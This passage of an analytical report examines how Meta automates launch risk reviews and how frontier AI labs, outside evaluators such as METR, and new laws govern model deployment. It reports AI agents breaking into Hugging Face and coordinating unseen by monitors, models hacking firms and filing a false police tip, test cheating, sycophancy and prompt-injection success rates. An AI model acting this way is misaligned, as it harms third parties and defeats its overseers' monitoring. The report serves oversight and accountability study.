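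Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". NPR reported that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts may be accurate, because many changes to a product for teenagers are trivial. If so, the outcome depends on how reliably the process separates trivial changes from serious ones. European users may see less of a difference because, according to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters will still make decisions about products and data in the EU.

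### The cuts of October 2025 and Meta's later account

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Most of those affected had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti told staff that moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had made compliance outcomes more accurate and reliable. Software would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review products with high or novel risks.

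Protti described the system publicly in March 2026, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and its experts used to spend hours collecting information and completing standard forms. The software can now fill in much of the paperwork, find the relevant legal requirements and scan proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback".

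Protti also wrote that AI usually does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. It isn't clear whether the experts check every launch beforehand or a selection of launches afterwards. The first would be ordinary human review sped up by AI, while the second would let most products reach users before anyone outside the team had looked at them.

| Question | What the press reported | What Meta says | What the public can't check |
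|---|---|---|---|
| How much has Meta automated? | Up to 90% of risk assessments, as a plan | Only low-risk decisions | The share today, and what counts as low-risk |
| When does a person review a launch? | Usually when the team asks | When the issue is novel or complex | How many risky launches no expert reviews |
| Are the results better? | Some current and former staff expect more harm | They are more accurate and reliable | Error rates before and after the change |
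| What happens after launch? | People audit low-risk updates | Meta audits automated decisions | How many it audits, how it picks them and what it finds |

The assessor can see more than the public, at least on privacy. But under the 2020 order, the assessor's report on the two years from about April 2025, when Meta was introducing the new process, wouldn't be due until about June 2027. The public might again get only a redacted version.

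### Arguments for and against

Meta's argument from volume is hard to dismiss. If the company did 30,000 reviews a year with 100 reviewers, each would have to finish more than one every working day. Reviewing small changes would leave them little time for a new kind of product. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people must still check the systems.

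Software is also more consistent than human reviewers. Two people may treat the same feature differently, and either may be more lenient on some days than others. Software is easier to test for rubber-stamping, too. Meta could run thousands of old launches through it, including ones that people had rejected, and measure how well it distinguishes acceptable launches from unacceptable ones. A committee could not review that many. Protti gives no results of such a test.

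*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a related system that approves code changes. The system filters out ineligible changes, estimates the risk of the rest, has a language model review the code and then runs further automated checks. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

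The system picks changes because they look safe, so those changes should cause fewer problems no matter who approves them. The figures show that software can identify code that rarely breaks things, but not that it reviews a given change better than a person would. The system also reads the code itself, not just a team's description of it. As in DORA's surveys, a feature that runs smoothly but harms its users may never count as a failure.

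Nagappan's data do support Meta's point about workload. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that received a timely review fell. Launch reviewers may face a similar increase if AI lets teams build features faster.

Former employees object mainly to product teams' lack of privacy expertise and to their incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive who spoke anonymously expected faster launches with less opposition to cause more harm.

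Krieger left before Meta introduced the new process, and people who have worked on reviews may overestimate how much good the reviews did. Another former employee told NPR that when Meta launches products, outsiders regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. If that was already true when people reviewed nearly everything, the old reviews must have missed some serious problems or failed to get them fixed.

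Protti is judging a system he is responsible for. Without error rates from before and after the change, neither side can prove its case. Evidence from elsewhere supports the critics' premises that developers often misdescribe their own products and that people tend to judge in favour of the side they work for. It gives less support to the critics' prediction, and nobody has measured whether Meta's software performs worse than the reviewers it replaced.

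### Where a questionnaire falls short

A system that judges a launch from a questionnaire can use only what the team reports. Before the errors were discovered, the Messenger Kids team could have truthfully written that it had designed the app to let children talk only to approved contacts. Even a reviewer, human or software, that assessed this answer without error would have approved an app that let children talk to unapproved contacts.

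Meta can reduce this problem by taking facts directly from its code, as the scans Protti describes may do. In October 2026 its engineers also described a tool that applies privacy rules when software accesses data (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyLib*). Such a tool doesn't have to rely on a team remembering what data its product uses. But it can't detect whether a chatbot gives a lonely 14-year-old bad advice, because the chatbot might do that using only permitted data.

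The team's own verification is another weak point. Suppose the software requires a team to keep a feature away from under-18s. The team tests a few accounts registered to 15-year-olds, sees that the feature doesn't appear, and honestly confirms that the safeguard works. But a 15-year-old who registered as 21 can still use the feature. A tester from outside the team might have tried that first. NPR doesn't describe what proof a team has to provide, whereas the EDPB's draft template for DPIAs asks for evidence from the live system.

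New risks may be the hardest problem, because people write questionnaires about risks they already know. On a form, a chatbot that answers questions can look a lot like a search box, and the ICO criticised Snap for not considering the difference. A team can ask for a human review if it recognises a new risk, but otherwise it will answer every question honestly and get its instant decision. A language model might notice something odd in a written description, but the job site's team wouldn't have mentioned applicants with weak English, because it hadn't thought of them.

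Instant answers could also teach teams which wording avoids extra work. People who write DPIAs already face this temptation when they choose a risk score. None of the reports suggests that Meta's teams do this, but some app developers worded their privacy declarations to get through Google's checks. Meta could guard against it by keeping every version of a team's answers and having a person review any project whose answers changed to indicate lower risk just before approval.

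### What an audit of a sample can find

Meta relies on later audits to catch what the software misses. How well these audits work depends on how many launches the auditors examine and how many faults they recognise.

Suppose a share *p* of launches is faulty and auditors pick *n* launches at random. The chance that any one of them is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of picking at least one faulty launch is therefore:

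1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a fault rate of 1% and a sample of 300, auditors have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, assuming they recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, the rate of faults they can find falls to 0.5%, and the chance drops to about 78%.

| Launches with a fault | Faults the auditors spot | Chance of finding one in 300 launches | Chance of finding one in 600 launches |
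|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | 45% |
| 0.1% | Half | 14% | 26% |

A few hundred audits a year can reveal a common problem, even at a very large company. If the auditors find that the software approved a feature because the questionnaire had no question about group chats, Meta can add one, search for similar features and correct them all. This is an advantage of software over a committee, whose mistakes may have no common cause.

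The same audit does little to prevent harm from any particular launch. If the software approves 20,000 launches a year and 200 of them are faulty, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of the faulty ones. The other 197 will stay in use unless those three lead Meta to them. Any single launch has a 1.5% chance of being sampled. Even if the auditors pick the worst launch of the year, they do so after its release, when millions of people may already have used it, which is too late if the feature has put children in touch with strangers.

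An audit that finds no faults can also miss many faulty launches. If auditors check 300 launches and would recognise every fault in them, but find none, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 200 launches a year in this example. If they would recognise only half the faults, the rate could plausibly be as high as 2%, or 400 launches a year.

Auditing more launches makes up for faults that auditors miss at random, but not for a kind of fault they always miss. Auditors who read only the questionnaire will overlook any fault the team left out of it, whether they audit 300 launches or 3,000. To find such faults, they need to use the product, inspect its code and read users' complaints.

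Meta could also make the same number of audits more useful by concentrating them where a fault would do the most harm. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 launches affect teenagers, and that 20 of them share a serious fault. A random sample of 300 from all launches has only a 26% chance of including at least one of the 20. If the auditors take half their sample from the launches that affect teenagers, the chance rises to at least 95%. But if they use the questionnaires to identify those launches, they will leave out of that group any launch whose team wrongly ticked "no".

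## Who clears frontier models, and what outside reviewers have found

Meta's questionnaire covers changes to its apps. Meta and the other large labs have published separate rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These rules leave the decision to people much higher in the company. They are most detailed about releasing a new model to the public, and much vaguer about other deployments, such as giving a frontier model to the lab's own staff or letting a model already in use do something new.

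### Who decides on a major release

OpenAI's rules date from April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classes a model's capability as "High" if it could worsen existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, including those on major model releases, according to the company's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how it meets new laws, but called the first one the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

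Anthropic revises its rules more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year. Every three to six months, Anthropic's own experts assess the catastrophic risks from its models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development and release can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

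The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* are less specific about who decides. Either company may have changed its procedure since.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's committee, which oversees the decisions |
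| Anthropic | In-house experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, which hear afterwards but must approve some cases first |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body | The same body, by rejecting the safety case |
| Meta | Internal experts, sometimes with outside ones | A leadership team | The same team, by asking for more tests or safeguards |

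Product teams don't approve major releases under any of these procedures. Most of the published rules instead cover a company's leadership approving the company's own models. Executives are further from the engineering and may care more about the company's reputation than about one team's deadline. But they still work for the company that gains from the launch, so this isn't independent review either.

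Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. The company's policy is stricter about outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with any of its employees. Anthropic sends them the Risk Report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes to have the outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, but doesn't promise this. Reviewers can publish objections but can't stop a release.

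The standard that Anthropic's executives apply has also become less fixed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy think tank GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its executives must now explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If their case depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

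Anthropic's argument about competition may be right, but weighing benefits against risks leaves more room for self-serving judgement than a fixed limit does. The executives who make that judgement also propose changes to the policy, although the board must approve them after consulting the Trust.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four failures to follow the policy in its first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but it also judged their seriousness itself, concluding that all four posed minimal risk. It then relaxed the deadline it had missed by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. It now commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures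 but not whether the results were safe.

### Updates, new tools and use inside the lab

A lab can change the risk from a model without releasing a new model. Suppose it lets an existing model send emails and buy things for users. The model's scores on dangerous-capability tests stay the same, but someone who tricks the model can now spend a user's money.

OpenAI's framework applies to significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and to small updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. The framework leaves it to OpenAI to decide whether a change is significant enough to be covered.

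Anthropic's policy has no separate procedure for smaller updates, new tools or fine-tuned versions. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis between Risk Reports if it determines that a newly released model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions and reviews major contracts, but the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a product manager or a committee would approve a new tool for sending emails. If product teams at these labs clear any frontier deployments, they are probably smaller changes like these.

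Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, and must later explain whether its decision to use the model still looks reasonable. Staff could therefore use a model for weeks before the public learns that it is unusually risky.

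Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a section on the review process before internal deployment. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude might catch errors, but it is hardly an independent reviewer of an assessment of Claude models.

Alan Chan of GovAI said in a briefing that labs often run models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Internal use has already caused serious trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the safety monitoring Anthropic uses for its public versions.

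A lab may reasonably switch off safeguards in a test to learn what the model could do without them, but it then depends entirely on keeping the model contained. Chan also concluded that if the tests labs publish before a release don't resemble how they use the model themselves, the public learns little from a good result about the risk from internal use.

### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has tested Anthropic's self-assessments several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and thought it represented most of the evidence clearly.

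METR was more critical two months later. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from using Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, to automate research was low. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its own staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it replaced human researchers altogether.

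METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published a second version of its review that accounted for the expected changes. So an outside reviewer can get a lab to improve its reasoning, as the ICO did with Snap. But the review, dated 8 May, covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had already announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

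### How close Anthropic was to its own threshold

METR's largest review concerned the same subject. Anthropic treats automated AI research as a major risk because it could bring on all the other dangers faster. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if two conditions hold:

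1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, meaning as much progress in one year as in two years before.
2. Automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review if it concludes that it has crossed the threshold and publishes only a heavily redacted Risk Report. As with a DPIA, the organisation's own rating therefore helps determine whether an outsider must be involved.

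In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models as of mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published with the less definite private version that METR read. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97,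 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was true, because Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed.

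The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they improved about as much in that time as they used to in 32 weeks.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR published the review together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

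METR's access to information from Anthropic was unusually broad. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists data on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing power it uses, how unreleased models score on tests, and what it expects from a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR also didn't use the unreleased models itself, and according to Brinsa it didn't ask to.

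Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledged that the redactions meant readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

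Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

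AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted the qualification about well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well results on tasks with clear answers apply to more complicated work.

Anthropic's threshold also uses a slightly different comparison from METR's. It compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to its research. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the company could double that rate without crossing the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless thinks that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the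 redacted evidence.

McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. This concern is legitimate, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But it doesn't explain the wording of the August report, since Anthropic could have written that the figure was close to two without revealing how it got there.

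On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The announcement came five days after METR's assessment. A week or so earlier, according to Cotra, the company had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's work may have influenced the change, but the timing doesn't prove it.

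This is one of the few cases in which an outsider has compared a lab's private self-assessment with its public one. It gives some support to the view that companies present their own risks favourably. But the gap was small, and METR agreed with the overall conclusion. Anthropic also gave METR the documents that revealed the gap, which a lab trying to hide its estimates would have been unlikely to do.

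METR still depends on Anthropic for access. An outside evaluator could fall into the same "access trap" as Waldman's privacy staff and soften its objections so that the company keeps inviting it back. METR's willingness to publish its disagreement is evidence that it hasn't done so, though nobody knows what it might have written if it didn't need future access.

### Closer access, and reviews of other labs

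Anthropic widened METR's access while the assessment was under way. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

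Most reviews have relied on much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Reviewers who read only a company's report can check its reasoning but not its facts. The same limit applied to the assessor who relied on Google's own statements about its privacy programme.

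The other labs have also given METR access, but the published work is less useful for judging their self-assessments. The broadest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission. It reported that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The pilot covered one month and one kind of risk. METR was making its own assessment, so the pilot doesn't show how often the four companies' self-assessments were wrong.

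METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on tests. METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading rested partly on OpenAI's description of its own model, which OpenAI gave in answers to a checklist of questions.

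In August 2026 METR published a short investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag their activity. Chan warned that the AI tools investigators used to read the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", so METR's account may have gaps too.

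### What staff have reported

Staff can see things that evaluators never ask about, but their accounts are harder to weigh than METR's because former employees may have grievances and the companies dispute some of what they say.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism deserves attention because few people knew more about how OpenAI described its own risks. But his criticism is general and doesn't identify a model that OpenAI should have held back.

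OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives the researchers' side. One, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

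OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three deny this and believe that all their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs. Koch and the other writers support AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, the dismissals could affect future reviews, because even an evaluator who works in the company's offices needs employees who are willing to explain things, and some may now say less. Some of Boeing's representatives likewise knew how to report undue pressure but feared the consequences.

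Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). His warning was about human extinction, so it is only indirect evidence about how Anthropic approves its models.

Anthropic's policy gives staff several ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary each quarter. Anthropic promises to protect people who report, but it hasn't committed to publishing how many reports it receives or what it does about them, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone uses the system.

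### How long problems stayed hidden

A lab that approves its own models also has to notice when an approval was wrong. In 2026, one such lab took weeks or months to find or disclose several problems.

One of Anthropic's classifiers, the software filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap for 11 months before Anthropic noticed. According to a security blogger's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found and disclosed the gap itself, but until then it had relied on the safeguard without properly checking that it worked.

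The other, smaller example is from July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic described the case in its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip did little damage because the police had marked it as spam, but a more harmful action might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

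Koch and the other writers accuse OpenAI of disclosing problems only under pressure. They write that it revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in response to criticism of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

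These cases weaken the argument that a lab can safely approve a model quickly because it will catch mistakes afterwards. They don't show which lab is slower to catch them, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more old problems than one that doesn't, and outsiders can't count undiscovered incidents.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn some of the labs' voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. This partly fills the gap in the labs' own rules about updates, though the developer is still the first to judge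 whether a modification is substantial.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

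Illinois goes further on outside checks. Its law, SB 315, also starts to apply at the beginning of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. How useful they are will depend on whether auditors test the safeguards or only check that the developer followed its own procedures.

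The EU regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses such as recruitment. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases have outsiders evaluate the model. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (2026).

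None of these laws requires a public authority to approve a frontier model before release, the way the FAA must approve an aircraft design. They also let the company choose who signs off. A lab could meet its duty to publish a framework with one that lets a product team approve everything below a certain level of risk.

The labs also keep their legal documents partly separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI's May 2026 framework carries over the "relevant parts" of its approach. A regulator may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary document, such as the Trust's power to approve Anthropic's outside reviewers.

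In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on pledges. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" and which commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require labs to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change how companies behave unless somebody also requires the companies to fix what the evaluators find, and that an evaluation could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

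The use of models inside the lab may be the hardest to regulate. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model once a lab sells it to the public, but not while the lab is still testing it with the safeguards off.

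## When a lab's product team could clear its own deployment

The labs' published rules don't settle who clears a new tool or a small update, so a product team might do it. For some frontier deployments, which include any change that widens what a frontier model may do, that could be perfectly sensible. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The team knows the product better than anyone else at the lab.
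2. The lab has already assessed the model underneath.
3. The change is small.
4. If the team makes a mistake, it will notice and can undo it.

If all four are true, a second reviewer mostly adds delay. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) makes the related argument that whoever bears the consequences of an AI system's action should have the final say over it. But the paper is about companies that use AI in their own business, and a lab's product team bears few of the consequences of its launches. If an assistant emails a user's medical history to a stranger, the user suffers most.

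### Which deployments fit the argument

| Deployment | Does the team know it best? | Has the lab assessed the model? | Is the change small? | Can the lab see and undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Update to a model in use | Partly | Only the old version | Hard to tell beforehand | Often, within days |
| New tool, such as a payment card | It knows how the tool works | Only without the tool | In code, perhaps | It can remove the tool, but not undo what the model did with it |
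| New group of users, such as teenagers | Often not | Only with other users | In code, yes | Slowly |
| New model | No, it is new to everyone | Not yet | No | Partly |
| Released weights | No | Perhaps | No | No |

A product team could most reasonably clear its own changes to the interface, but even these can affect safety. Snap, for example, moved My AI's warning about sensitive information to a support page, where teenagers were unlikely to see it.

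Updates are harder to judge, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they seem to have made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The results of the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and launched the update.

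OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This quick response supports the fourth premise. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a great many of them, and restoring the old version couldn't undo anything they had done on the new one's advice. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It doesn't say how many people were harmed, if any, or which group decided to launch, so this may not have been self-approval.

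A new group of users can change the risk even if the product stays the same. A team that built its product for adults may know very little about how 14-year-olds will use it. *From More to Better* (2026) gives a similar example about new uses: a two-week trial of a coding agent might cover routine debugging, but users may later use the agent to move code between systems.

The argument fails completely for released weights, because the lab can't take them back and the team can't control what other people do to them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), people can retrain or attack a model to recover dangerous capabilities that its developer tried to remove.

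### Uncertain tests and small changes in access

Privacy reviewers and auditors also make difficult judgements, but they can usually establish the basic facts. A tester can check whether an app sends location data, and an auditor can look up whether a second person approved a payment.

Tests of a model's abilities give less certain answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than users will have, and that small differences in a prompt can change the result. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

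The same review finds that labs' safety frameworks focus on what models can do and are less systematic about the access a product gives them. This weakens the second premise, because access can matter a great deal. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. OpenAI describes a hypothetical email that tricks an AI agent into forwarding the user's tax documents.

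VentureBeat reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed when Anthropic tested it in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated software through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A team that saw only the coding result would have had good reason to think the model was safe from such attacks.

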